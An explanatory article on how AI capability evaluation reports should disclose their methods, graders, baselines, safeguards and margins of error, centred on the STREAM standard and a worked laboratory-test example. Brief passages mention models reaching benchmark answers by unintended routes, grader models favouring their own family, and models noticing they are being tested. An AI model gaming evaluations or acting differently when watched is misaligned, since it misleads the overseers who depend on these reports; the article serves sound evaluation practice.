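# How AI capability evaluation reports should disclose their evidence and its reliability

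## What an evaluation report is and why its evidence is hard to check

A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do. Developers test their models on everything from school mathematics to software repair, but the highest-stakes tests concern abilities that could cause serious harm, such as helping someone make a pathogen or break into a computer network. The developer usually publishes the results alongside the model, in what the industry calls a model card or system card. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for such documents, calls them "model reports". The evaluator is whoever runs the test, which may be the developer, an outside organisation or a government institute.

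A capability evaluation measures what a model can do and, as far as possible, excludes how it tends to behave. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm. A model that refuses every question about nerve agents may still be able to answer them, and a user who bypasses the refusals would get the answers. Evaluators therefore often test a version of the model without its safeguards.

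### Four kinds of test

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, has examples of most of the methods in use.

The simplest kind of evaluation is the question benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a multiple-choice benchmark with images, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 and human experts averaged 0.221. The experts' average is a baseline, meaning the score of people or another system on the same test, and without it 0.58 would look mediocre.

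In an agent task, the model must use tools to carry out a long piece of work. The harness is the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions during a test. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 two long virology tasks, each requiring the complete design of a process for acquiring a pathogen. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87, and Anthropic considers scores above 0.80 notable.

In red-teaming, experts try to draw harmful behaviour out of the model and then judge the results. Anthropic's panel rated the model's help with weapons scenarios on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (insights that few experts in the world could offer). The biologists' median was 2. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, but a third gave it 0, so the result depends a good deal on which expert does the testing.

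A human uplift study tests whether people do better with the model than with ordinary means such as internet search. Stronger designs randomly assign people to one condition or the other. Anthropic's card describes a less controlled exercise in which biologists, each paired with a specialist in language models, planned a defence against an engineered crop fungus. Seven of nine participants judged the task impossible without the model, but the opinion of people who had the model is weaker evidence than a comparison with people who lacked it.

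All four kinds depend on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools, training and computing power that the evaluator uses to bring out the model's best performance. A low score can mean that the model lacks the ability or that the evaluator put little effort into elicitation. McCaslin and colleagues note that readers of model reports often cannot tell which.

### Who writes the reports and who relies on them

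Developers write most evaluation reports and run most of the tests themselves. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in-house, with contributions from outside groups such as METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Some government institutes publish their own results, though the American one has stopped, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

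Readers of evaluation reports include regulators, companies that want to build on the model, rival laboratories, journalists, academics, and groups that grade the developers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, for instance, credited Anthropic with solid evaluations of autonomous research ability and with strong elicitation.

The most immediate decisions are whether to release a model and with what safeguards. For example, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same underlying model. Anthropic judged that it could help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. The public therefore gets Fable, which blocks high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, and only vetted users get direct access to Mythos.

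Regulation draws on the same kind of evidence. For example, dangerous-capability tests are a key part of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. McCaslin and colleagues argue that thorough documentation protects governments from both too much and too little caution. They add that the stakes are highest when a developer releases a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for anyone to download, because the developer often cannot reverse the release.

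### From two pages to two hundred

The model card began as a much more modest document. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), presented at a conference in January 2019, proposed a record of one to two pages with nine sections, running from basic details and intended use to caveats. The paper was a response to uneven performance, such as the disproportionate errors that commercial face recognition systems made on darker-skinned women, which came to light only after the systems were in use. It therefore called for separate test results for each group of people, and its worked examples were a smile detector and a toxic comment detector. None of the nine sections concerns dangerous abilities. Even then, developers did not have to reveal proprietary training techniques, and the entry for training data warns that it "may not be possible to provide in practice".

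On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, model cards stayed short. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, a 2025 census of the site, covered about 1.25 million cards and found a median length of 238 words. It also found that about a third of models had no card. A 2024 analysis by Liang and colleagues, summarised in *MetaGAI* (2026), found that evaluation and limitation sections are often missing or incomplete.

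The large developers instead publish long, wide-ranging documents. Meta argued that risk arises across the whole chain of data, model and product, and *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) credits the company with formalising the system card on that basis. Anthropic's September 2026 card is more than 210 pages long and covers seven areas, from weapons to the model's welfare. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) has sections on jailbreaks, mental health, hallucination and deception of users, among many other topics. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) concludes from eight such releases that these documents are no longer minor supplements, even though the evidence that matters most to the decision can remain inside the company.

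### Why outsiders cannot repeat the test

A reader who doubts an evaluation of a frontier model can rarely rerun it, although in most experimental sciences a reader can in principle repeat the experiment. McCaslin and colleagues concede that even a highly detailed report may not make a rerun possible, because the model version, the test or the surrounding software may be private.

Several of the biology scores in Anthropic's September card come from an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot, a version of the model with its safeguards removed. Using it was sensible, because refusals would have lowered the scores. But customers can't use that snapshot, so they can't check the scores.

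The questions are often private too. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes safety results for dozens of models but withholds the test items to prevent contamination, which is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Even when a benchmark is public, the developer may have run a modified version. For its report on the o3 model, OpenAI used ProtocolQA, a published set of multiple-choice questions on laboratory protocols, but made the questions open-ended. McCaslin and colleagues accept that such changes can improve a test, but they object that outsiders cannot follow the changes without good documentation.

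Small technical choices can also affect which model scores higher. Before the September card, Anthropic updated its version of the Virology Capabilities Test to work with newer models' settings. On the old version, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56. On the new one, Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59. Anthropic does not consider the differences meaningful, and it is probably right, but a reader who saw only one version's scores would rank the models differently depending on which version it was.

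Reports can also contain mistakes that only the developer can find. In November 2025, Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, which had said that the model was trained only on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, a puzzle benchmark. Anthropic had in fact trained it on a reshuffled mixture that included the public test set. The correction also replaced a chart of scores on that test set with scores from a semi-private set, on which Anthropic did not train. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic lowered a score from 86.81% to 86.57% after an improved check flagged 11 cases in which the model had reached answers by unintended routes. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing both corrections, but it is hard to see how an outsider could have found either mistake from the original documents.

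Much of this is harder to accept because evaluators are not disinterested. A developer has a product to launch, and outside evaluators depend on developers for access. The developer also cannot publish everything. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the usual reasons: some of the information would help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive.

### What "83%" leaves out

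An invented case, the laboratory test, makes the difficulty concrete. An evaluator wants to know whether a model can help people whose biology experiments have gone wrong. The set-up is this:

- The test has 100 private written questions on laboratory troubleshooting, four on each of 25 procedures.
- A second AI model grades the answers.
- The tested model scores 83, and human experts score 65.
- The evaluator fixed a rule-out threshold of 60 in advance. A rule-out threshold is a score below which the evaluator concludes that the capability is absent.

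Suppose the model report contained only the sentence "the model scored 83% on an evaluation of laboratory troubleshooting". Readers could not tell whether that is a good result, although most would assume so. The model in fact beat the experts by 18 points, but if they had scored 95%, it would have trailed them by 12. If the questions had been multiple choice with four options, blind guessing would have scored about 25%. Written answers avoid that problem but need a grader, and the sentence omits that the grader was a machine. It also omits which version of the model was tested, whether its safeguards were on, whether it could search the web, and how many attempts it had.

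The missing threshold is probably the worst omission. The evaluator chose 60% as the score below which the model would be judged to lack the capability. The model scored 83%, so the evaluator cannot rule the capability out, but the evaluator never chose a score that would prove the model has it. A model can write good answers about a failed experiment and still be little use to a novice in the laboratory, and the test doesn't measure how well a novice performs with the model's help. A company that sells laboratory software might put the 83% in an advertisement, and a biosecurity official might take it as grounds for stricter safeguards, but neither has enough information to know whether they are interpreting it correctly.

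### Good test, good report, sound conclusion

Someone who distrusts the 83% may doubt the test, the description of the test, or the inference drawn from it. These doubts need different answers but are easy to confuse. STREAM (McCaslin et al.) covers only the quality of reporting, not whether the evaluation was good or whether the developer interpreted the risk correctly.

A weak test can be reported candidly. One of Anthropic's evaluations tests whether a model can design DNA fragments that assemble into a virus and evade gene-synthesis companies' screening. In the September card, Anthropic warns that the automatic grader may reject valid approaches and pass designs that would never produce a working virus, and it plans to drop the test from future cards. Readers therefore know to give the score little weight, which is what good reporting should achieve. A good test can also be reported in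 too little detail. For its Claude 4 report, Anthropic ran a controlled trial of AI assistance in acquiring and planning bioweapons. The trial may have been excellent, but McCaslin and colleagues think that such trials, though potentially very informative, may have limited value if third parties cannot scrutinise the methods.

A conclusion may not follow from a result even when the test and the report are both sound. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) applies two questions from the journal clubs of her graduate training in science: what did the researchers actually measure, and what claims does that support? In the laboratory test, the evaluator measured written answers about procedures that had gone wrong. The result supports the claim that the evaluator cannot rule out troubleshooting ability, but not the claim that the model could guide an amateur through making a weapon.

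Such disputes are already common. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards, agreed with Anthropic that its next model, Mythos 5.2, stayed below the higher of its two biological thresholds, but objected that nobody could tell what score would have crossed it. He rejected Anthropic's conclusion that the model also stayed below the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic had tied that threshold partly to a doubling in the pace of its own AI progress, and METR had just estimated the acceleration inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3, for a closely related internal model. Given those figures, Mowshowitz thought nobody could say with confidence that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold.

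## Recording how a test was built, run and scored

An outsider can challenge an evaluator's conclusion only if the report records how the evaluator reached it. STREAM (McCaslin et al., August 2025) lists 28 things to record about a benchmark of chemical or biological ability, in six groups: threat relevance, construction and grading, elicitation, performance, baselines, and interpretation.

The standard grew out of a checklist that Luca Righetti, one of its co-authors, wrote for analysing reports on weapons-related tests. The three lead authors each extended the checklist separately, merged their drafts, and took comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Five people then used a near-final version to score two recent model reports, and the team reworded criteria in response. The team also tried to make the criteria hard to satisfy with filler. For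 example, a reviewer checks whether the report gives the question-writers' experience in the field, rather than whether it "describes how the test was developed".

On each criterion, a report earns half a point for meeting a minimum and the other half for meeting a further requirement. If it misses the minimum, it gets nothing. McCaslin and colleagues think outsiders can properly scrutinise an evaluation only if its report earns full marks on every criterion, so half a point rewards good faith but isn't a pass. Which criteria apply depends partly on whether people or a model graded the answers and whether there is a human baseline. The laboratory test, which uses a model as grader and compares results with those of human experts, would be scored on 23 of the 28 criteria.

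### One document, and only the reporting

Information counts towards a STREAM score only if it appears in the model report itself. For example, if a benchmark's designers published human experts' scores in their own paper, a developer that runs the benchmark but leaves those scores out of its report gets no credit for a baseline. McCaslin and colleagues want readers to have all the evidence in one place, so that they don't miss anything important. Developers often shorten or alter a benchmark, and having to copy out the original human scores probably also makes them more likely to ask whether those scores still apply to the version they ran.

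The rule requires little repetition. A developer can describe its threat models, safeguards and standard settings once for all its biological tests. If it used an open-source framework for running agents, it only needs to name the framework.

McCaslin and colleagues chose to judge only the reporting because they had limited time and wanted a standard that was easy to use. They also wanted different reviewers to give the same report similar scores. Reviewers can agree more easily on whether a report gives the number of questions than on whether the questions are any good, which two biologists may well disagree about.

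A bad test can get full marks under STREAM. If nobody compared the automatic grader with human graders, the report still gets the whole point for briefly explaining why. The same applies if the evaluator never tried the model under other conditions. McCaslin and colleagues accept this and warn readers not to use a STREAM score to judge whether a model is safe.

### What the test is meant to show

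The three criteria on threat relevance cover how a test relates to a threat model, which is an account of who might cause harm, by what route, and with what help from an AI model. At a minimum, the report must name the capability the test measures and the threat model it informs. In McCaslin and colleagues' example, the actors are a small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000. For the full point, the report must also explain why the test is a suitable measure and disclose any major gap between the test and the real world.

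Without a record of how a test was built, run and scored, readers can mistake a worrying result for a reassuring one. Scale AI, a data company, built a chemistry benchmark called DualChem with the US government's AI testing centre. It has 600 questions on chemistry with both harmless and harmful uses, and the best models reach about 67% accuracy, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Someone who saw only that figure could not tell whether the models are good at recognising dangerous requests or good at answering them.

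The report must also tell readers how much the score can prove. At a minimum, it must state whether a result could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the capability. To earn the full point, it must give the score ranges that would count as such evidence, such as a rule-out threshold, explain why they were chosen, and say whether the evaluator chose them before the run. A developer is exempt from these requirements if it acknowledges that the test played little part in its safety assessment, which is also useful for readers to know.

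The report needs at least one sample question with an answer. The developer may black out dangerous parts if readers can still see how complex the task is. To earn the full point, the developer must also state whether the sample is typical, because readers who see one easy question will underrate a hard test.

### Questions, answer keys and graders

Construction and grading is the largest group, with nine criteria. The report must state how many questions the model answered. If the evaluator used only part of a longer test, the report must also give the original number of questions and explain how the subset was chosen to earn the full point. An evaluator who kept only the hardest questions would make a strong model look weak, and readers who recognized the benchmark would compare the score with results from the full test.

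The next item to report is the format of the answers. Multiple-choice questions allow guessing, and their wording can give away the right option. Written answers need a more subjective marking guide. It also isn't obvious which formats are harder. Some test designers have found that questions with an unspecified number of correct options are harder for models than written ones, because good prose can hide gaps in knowledge. For the full point, the report must explain any scoring rule that a reader would not expect. If the evaluator departed from the method that the benchmark's designers recommended, the report must explain how and why.

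OpenAI's open-ended version of ProtocolQA, used in its 2025 report on o3, shows why reports should record changes to a test. OpenAI wanted a harder and more realistic test, but performance on open-ended and multiple-choice questions may correlate poorly, so readers can't draw conclusions from the difference between o3's result and published scores on the original ProtocolQA. Human scores on the multiple-choice version are no longer a fair comparison either. Open-ended answers also need a grader, which multiple-choice answers don't, so three more of STREAM's criteria apply.

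The report should also state where the answer key or marking guide came from. For an unmodified public benchmark, naming the benchmark and its designers' institution meets the minimum. Otherwise the report must give the qualifications and affiliation of the people who wrote the key, and for the full point it must describe any checks on their work. A key that rejects a correct answer because it is in unexpected units makes the model look less able than it is, and in a test of dangerous abilities, underestimating the model is more worrying than overestimating it.

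If people graded the answers, the report must at least give their qualifications and affiliation, summarise their instructions, and state whether they knew which answers came from a model and whether they largely agreed. For full points, it must also give the number of graders, how the evaluator recruited them, how they settled disagreements, and a statistic for their agreement. If a model did the grading, the report must at least name it, outline its instructions, and state whether anyone checked its marks. For full points, it must also include a sample prompt, any modifications to the grader, the number of times the grader marked each answer, and a measure of how far it agreed with human experts or another grader. The grader's name matters because McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that models recognise others from the same family and mark them more generously.

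### The version, the safeguards and the harness

The first elicitation criterion requires the report to identify the version that the evaluator tested and to state whether it matches the released model, because readers naturally assume that it does. To earn the full point when the versions differ, the report must also estimate the difference in ability. A brief description is enough, since there is no established way to measure the difference.

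The second criterion concerns safeguards. At a minimum, the report must list the safeguards that were active and state whether the evaluator tried to get around them. For the full point, it must describe how hard the evaluator tried, for instance in hours of work, or explain why the evaluator didn't need to try. Otherwise, a low score could reflect refusals that a determined user would overcome. Removing safeguards doesn't always raise the score, however. In one OpenAI model report, the version with safeguards scored higher than the version without them on two chemical and biological tests, possibly because the training that removes refusals also does some damage to the model. McCaslin and colleagues recommend testing both versions.

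The third covers everything else the evaluator did to bring out the model's best work. The minimum is a list of methods: the style of prompt, the tools, any surrounding software, and whether the evaluator took the best of several answers. The full point requires enough detail to judge the effort, including limits on time and length, the settings that control randomness, and sample prompts if possible. "We used custom fine-tuning" would not be enough without a description of the data and the method.

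The harness alone can change a result greatly. McCaslin and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Davidson and colleagues that a single technique, such as adding software that lets a model work as an agent, can raise the model's benchmark score enough to rival much larger models. For example, a model might score 60% under a standard harness that treats every developer's model alike, and 95% under a harness that its own developer built for it.

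Both numbers would be legitimate. The 60% is the right one for comparing the model with a rival, but for a dangerous ability the higher figure would usually matter more, because an attacker with some skill can also build a better harness. A report that gave either number without naming the harness would mislead some readers.

### Scores and comparisons

To meet the minimum standard for reporting performance, a report must give a suitable summary of the scores and a measure of their uncertainty. For full points, it must also state the number of runs, explain the choice of summary, and give figures in the text or label them clearly, so that readers don't have to estimate them from a chart. McCaslin and colleagues expect the mean and the maximum to be the most useful summaries in most cases. The mean describes the model's usual behaviour, while the maximum can reveal an occasional very dangerous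 answer from a model whose average is harmless.

The report must also give results under other important conditions, such as with and without tools, or say that the developer did not test them. In the standard's invented example, a model averages 47.3% under ordinary conditions but reaches 63.7% with extra software, higher limits and the best of five attempts. The criterion exists partly to discourage developers from reporting only the lower figure to reassure readers.

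A report should document its baselines as carefully as the model's own score. For human participants, it must state how many there were, their qualifications, their scores, how long they had and what resources they could use. For full credit, it must also give the recruitment method, a margin of error, the incentives, the time participants actually spent, and any differences between their test and the model's. Readers need these details to interpret a claim that a model is "better than experts", because the experts may have been few, hurried, unpaid or working outside their speciality. If they did badly for those reasons, the model will look more dangerous than it is.

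A developer with no human baseline must explain why and offer some other way to interpret the score. Acceptable reasons include legal obstacles and evidence that models surpassed human experts on this kind of test long ago. A developer whose model is well behind the frontier may compare it with a stronger model instead. But McCaslin and colleagues warn that with such comparisons, each model may look unremarkable beside the last one, and nobody may notice that all of them have become dangerous.

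### From the score to the decision

The five criteria on interpretation can apply once to a whole set of tests. At a minimum, the report must state its conclusion about the model's capability and risk, and what the developer did as a result. To earn the full point, it must also explain how much each test contributed to that conclusion and include any important evidence from elsewhere. Without this explanation, readers tend to give every test in a long report the same weight.

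The report must also state what results would have changed the conclusion. For the full point, it must say whether the developer registered these criteria in advance, publicly or with a credible third party. Such disclosure would have addressed Mowshowitz's complaint that nobody could tell what score would have crossed the higher biological threshold for Mythos 5.2.

The other three criteria are less common in scientific papers. The first is a forecast of how much better the model might perform within three to six months, as users find ways to get more out of it. If the developer releases the weights, the forecast must also cover the next 12 to 24 months. Full credit requires reasons and a tentative prediction of when a model in the same family might reach an important threshold. The second is how long the safety team had to consider the results before release, and full credit requires a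 rough number of days. In some past releases, the team had only hours or days. The third is whether anyone seriously disagreed, and full credit requires a summary of the dispute and how the developer handled it. Together, these disclosures keep readers from treating a rushed or disputed judgement as settled, or from assuming that it will stay accurate.

### What the government guidance adds

STREAM's first version covers only chemical and biological benchmarks, although its authors think it would be fairly easy to extend. Government bodies have since written broader guidance. In January 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US testing centre, asked for comments on a draft, NIST AI 800-2. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft sets out voluntary practices in three parts: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running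 the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. It is mainly for technical staff, so most of it covers how to do a test well, and reporting comes last.

The government institutes of nine countries and the European Union built on that draft in *Best Practice* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Canada's innovation department, ISED, then wrote a shorter post for the network on reporting alone, *What information should AI evaluators share?* The department asks evaluators of every kind to disclose the purpose of the test, the method, the specifications of the model and its settings, the limits of the result, and any conflicts of interest.

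All these documents overlap heavily with STREAM in asking evaluators to explain what they wanted to measure, identify the model and its settings, describe the scoring, check automatic graders against people, and report uncertainty. But the agreement among the government documents is weaker confirmation than it looks, because they were not developed independently. The network names NIST AI 800-2 as its main foundation, and ISED describes its advice as consistent with both. NIST (2026) also says it contributed to the consensus that network members reached at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, before the draft came out.

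The network's most useful advice is on elicitation. It advises evaluators to divide their questions into separate sets: a handful for exploration, typically 70–80% for tuning prompts and settings, and 20–30% for the final score. An evaluator who tunes the prompt on the same questions that produce the final score may get a prompt that suits those questions and little else. The network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in the field. The percentages are a rule of thumb. On a test of 100 questions, they would leave only 20–30 for the final score, which is too few for a useful result, so a small test needs extra practice questions.

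Evaluators should also record the settings they tried and discarded, and the company that hosted the model, since some hosts run compressed versions with noticeably different abilities. They should keep full logs of the tested model and the grader, with the exact version of the test code. If the model remarks that it is probably in a test, the report should mention it. According to the guide, scoring should always be the same for every model being compared, but prompts and settings may differ if the aim is to measure each model's best performance. This distinction is useful for harnesses too.

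ISED pays more attention to the setting in which people will use the model. A test may represent an ordinary user who asks once or an attacker who rephrases the same request hundreds of times, and readers need to know which. They also need to know the age, language and regional slant of the questions. Age matters because the correct answer to a question such as "Who is the current Prime Minister of Canada?" changes over time. The post's largest addition is the disclosure of conflicts of interest, which STREAM covers only indirectly, through the affiliations of question-writers and graders and the developer's role in building the test.

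ISED also points evaluators to a report template from CAISI. It predicts that templates will become more common but argues that they should stay flexible, because a rigid format can encourage developers to game it. STREAM has a points system and goes much further on interpretation, which the network's guide leaves out.

None of this guidance fully covers human uplift studies. McCaslin and colleagues give only preliminary advice, chiefly that evaluators should disclose how they chose the task and its measures and whether they consulted experts. In November 2026, the US centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence according to FedScoop, asked for comments on a draft about such studies. The request appears in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

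### A method entry for the laboratory test

A complete entry for the laboratory test might look like this. All the details are invented, and a real entry would name the models.

| Item | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Purpose | The test measures whether the model can work out why a biology experiment failed. It informs our assessment of the risk that a novice gets expert advice on making a pathogen. It does not measure what a novice could do in a laboratory with that advice. |
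| Meaning of the score | We would treat a score below 60 as strong evidence that the model lacks expert troubleshooting ability. We fixed this threshold before testing the model. We set it just under the experts' average because written questions are easier than laboratory work. A score of 60 or more does not prove that the model has the ability. |
| Questions | 100 private written questions, four on each of 25 procedures. The model answered all of them. |
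| Sample question | "A PCR (a reaction that copies DNA) gives no product, but the positive control works. What is the likeliest cause, and what should I do next?" This question is not one of the 100 and is easier than most of them. |
| Sample answer | "The control shows that the reagents work, so something in your sample is probably blocking the reaction. Dilute the sample tenfold and try again." |
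| Marking guide | Two molecular biologists with doctorates wrote the questions and the guide. Two others checked them, and we replaced six questions on which the checkers disagreed. |
| Scoring | One point for an answer with the right cause and a workable next step. No partial marks. |
| Grader | An unmodified commercial model from a different developer. It marked each answer three times, and the majority decided. |
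| Grader's prompt | "Compare the answer with the marking guide. Give 1 if it has both the cause and a workable next step. Otherwise give 0." |
| Check on the grader | Two biologists jointly marked 50 of the model's answers, chosen at random, without seeing the grader's marks. They agreed with it on 45. Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance, was 0.70. |
| Model version | A snapshot from two weeks before release, without safety training. It scored within one point of the released model on a public biology benchmark. |
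| Safeguards | None were active. The model refused no questions, so we did not try to bypass refusals. |
| Prompt and tools | The prompt asked the model to reason before answering. We chose it from eight candidates, using 40 practice questions outside the test. The model had no web search or other tools. |
| Settings | Highest reasoning effort, temperature 1, at most 16,000 tokens per answer, one attempt per question. |
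| Result | 83 correct answers in one full run. We report the total because every question carries equal weight. |
| Other conditions | We did not test the model with web search because we ran out of time before release. |
| Human baseline | 12 molecular biologists with doctorates and at least five years of laboratory work. We recruited them through two universities. They answered all 100 questions and averaged 65. The same grader marked their answers. |
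| Experts' conditions | Up to ten hours over two days, with web search but no AI tools. They spent about five minutes on each question. We paid $150 an hour, with a bonus for scores above 70. |

Some of these lines change what the 83% means. The experts could search the web and the model could not, so the 18-point gap may understate the model's advantage. The model might also score higher with a search tool, so a user who has one might get more out of it. The line on other conditions discloses unfinished work, but under STREAM it earns as much credit as a result would have.

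The model's score still needs a margin of error to meet STREAM's minimum, and the experts' average needs one for full credit. Following ISED would also mean stating the evaluator's interests. The overall judgement of risk would go elsewhere in the model report, because it also depends on other tests.

### The burden on safety teams

Safety teams may have little time for such entries, because developers write model reports to commercial deadlines, and several internal teams and outside evaluators often contribute under heavy pressure. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that STREAM shouldn't require significantly more effort than a rigorous evaluation already does. When they wrote sample answers, they found that a few sentences were enough for many criteria. They also supply a three-page template and suggest that outside evaluators fill in the parts they know best. They argue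 that a clear list may even save time, because a team in a hurry no longer has to work out what to include.

Their evidence for this is fairly thin. They asked AI companies and outside evaluators for feedback and adjusted the standard. But the sample answers describe invented tests, and writing those answers is easier than collecting facts from several teams in the week before a launch. Still, the reply is convincing for most of the laboratory test's entry, because the number of questions, the model version and the token limit are all in the evaluator's files.

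Unlike the other items, the grader check and the human baseline require extra work before a developer can report them. Twelve experts at $150 an hour for up to ten hours each could cost $18,000 before bonuses. STREAM doesn't require either one. A developer without a human baseline can explain why and offer another point of comparison, and a developer that didn't check its grader can explain why. This keeps the burden of reporting low but puts little direct pressure on developers to do the expensive checks. Evaluators with small budgets also get little guidance on which checks to prioritize, since the network considers that question still open.

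## Stating measurement error and known faults in the test

The method entry for the laboratory test gives a score of 83 and no margin of error. The test's 100 questions are a sample of the troubleshooting questions the evaluator could have asked, and a different 100 would probably have produced a slightly different score. This sampling error is the easiest error in an evaluation to calculate, though often not the largest.

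### The margin around 83

If the questions are independent of one another, the standard error (roughly, the typical gap between the score and the model's true success rate on such questions) depends only on the score and the number of questions:

√(0.83 × 0.17 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.038, or 3.8 points

The quick way to get a 95% confidence interval is to go 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, which gives 76 to 90. This shortcut fails near the ends of the scale. A model with a perfect score would have a margin of zero, which is absurd after only 100 questions. The Wilson interval avoids the problem by working out the standard error from each possible true rate p, and keeping every p that is compatible with the result:

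|0.83 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ 100)

The solutions run from about 74% to 89%, the same range ISED gives for 83 out of 100. For a perfect score, the Wilson interval is 96% to 100%.

Running the model ten times on the same 100 questions would average out the randomness in its answers, but it would not remove the error that comes from testing only that sample of questions. A report that gives only the variation between runs therefore makes the result look more precise than it is. Reports should state which kind of variation their intervals cover.

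Suppose the 12 experts' scores had a standard deviation of 9 points. The standard error of their average would be 9 ÷ √12, or 2.6 points, and the 95% interval would run from about 59 to 71. This interval uses a multiplier of 2.2 rather than 1.96 because there are so few experts.

### Questions that come in groups

The laboratory test has four questions on each of 25 procedures, and a model that answers one question on a procedure correctly tends to answer the other three correctly. The 100 questions therefore carry less information than 100 unrelated ones.

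The size of the loss depends on the correlation within groups, which is 0 if questions on the same procedure are no more alike than any others, and 1 if the model always gets all four right or all four wrong. With groups of four and a correlation of 0.3, the variance is multiplied by

1 + (4 − 1) × 0.3 = 1.9

The standard error grows by the square root of that factor, from 3.8 to about 5.2 points. The test gives about as much information as 53 independent questions would, and the Wilson interval widens to 71–91. The correlation of 0.3 is made up for this example, but an evaluator can estimate the actual correlation from the results. Readers usually can't, because they see only the total score, so the report should describe the groups and account for them in the error it states.

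METR (2026) reports an interval for each model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs. The test uses about 230 tasks from about 80 families of similar tasks. To get the interval, METR recalculates the time horizon on many random resamples of its data, drawing families first, then tasks within them, then attempts at each task.

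Margins of error matter most when a result is reassuring. The score of 83 is far enough above the rule-out threshold of 60 that the grouping doesn't change the conclusion. But under the evaluator's rule, a score of 55 would count as strong evidence that the model lacks the ability, even though the interval would run from 42 to 68. The model would have to score 46 or less for the whole interval to fall below 60. An evaluator should therefore decide in advance whether the threshold applies to the score or to the top of its interval.

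### Comparing 83 with 87

Suppose a second model takes the same test and scores 87. If we ignore the groups, its interval is 79–92, which overlaps with the first model's 74–89. ISED uses these two scores to suggest that, when intervals overlap, there may be no statistical reason to believe one model is better. That conclusion is right for 83 and 87, but checking for overlap does not reliably show whether two scores differ.

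If the models had answered separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference would be √(3.8² + 3.4²), or about 5.0 points. Checking whether the intervals overlap is too strict, because it in effect adds the two standard errors and gets 7.1. For example, a model that scored 94 would have an interval of 88–97, which overlaps slightly with 74–89. But if the two models were equally good, a gap of 11 points or more would arise less than 3% of the time.

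A paired comparison is better still, because both models answered the same questions. Only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong help to separate them. Suppose there are ten of these, three that the first model got right and seven that the second did. If the models were equally good, each of the ten would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would happen about 34% of the time. Pairing reduces the standard error of the difference from 5.0 to 3.1 points, but the evidence that the second model is better remains weak.

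A four-point lead on 100 questions cannot be significant at the usual 5% level under this method. Even the most lopsided split, four to zero, would happen by chance 12.5% of the time. On 400 questions, a four-point lead with a split of 28 to 12 would happen by chance only about 2% of the time.

A report that ranks models should therefore give the seven and the three as well as the totals. If the questions come in groups, the evaluator should compare the models procedure by procedure.

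### When the grader makes mistakes

According to the method entry, two biologists agreed with the automatic grader on 45 of 50 answers. The score of 83 would be about ten points too high if all five disagreements were wrong answers that the grader passed, and about ten points too low if they were all right answers that it failed. The agreement rate doesn't distinguish between these cases, so a report needs to state separately how often the grader passes wrong answers and how often it fails right ones.

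Suppose a larger check finds that the grader passes 10% of wrong answers and fails 5% of right ones. If t is the true share of right answers, then

0.83 = 0.95t + 0.10(1 − t)

so t = 0.73 ÷ 0.85, or about 86%. It may seem odd that the corrected score is higher when the grader is more likely to pass a wrong answer than to fail a right one. But the model gives far more right answers than wrong ones. In every 100 answers, the grader fails about four right ones and passes only one or two wrong ones.

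The same correction leaves the experts' average at about 65, because at that level the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out. The model's lead grows from 18 points to 21. This assumes the grader makes each kind of mistake as often on human answers as on the model's. The evaluator should check this, since people under time pressure write differently from the model.

The correction also widens the margin of error. Dividing by 0.85 stretches the interval from 71–91 to 71–95, and this assumes the grader's error rates are exact, which they won't be. A check of 400 answers would contain only about 56 wrong ones, too few to measure a 10% error rate precisely. A careful report would give the raw score, the corrected score and the size of the check.

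### Faulty questions

These calculations don't help if the questions are faulty. SWE-bench Verified, once the standard test of coding ability, has 500 problems from public software projects. A model must write a fix that passes tests it can't see. Three experts reviewed each candidate problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024, but many faults remained.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. About a third had tests that required details missing from the problem description, such as a particular function name. Nearly a fifth had tests for features that weren't in the description.

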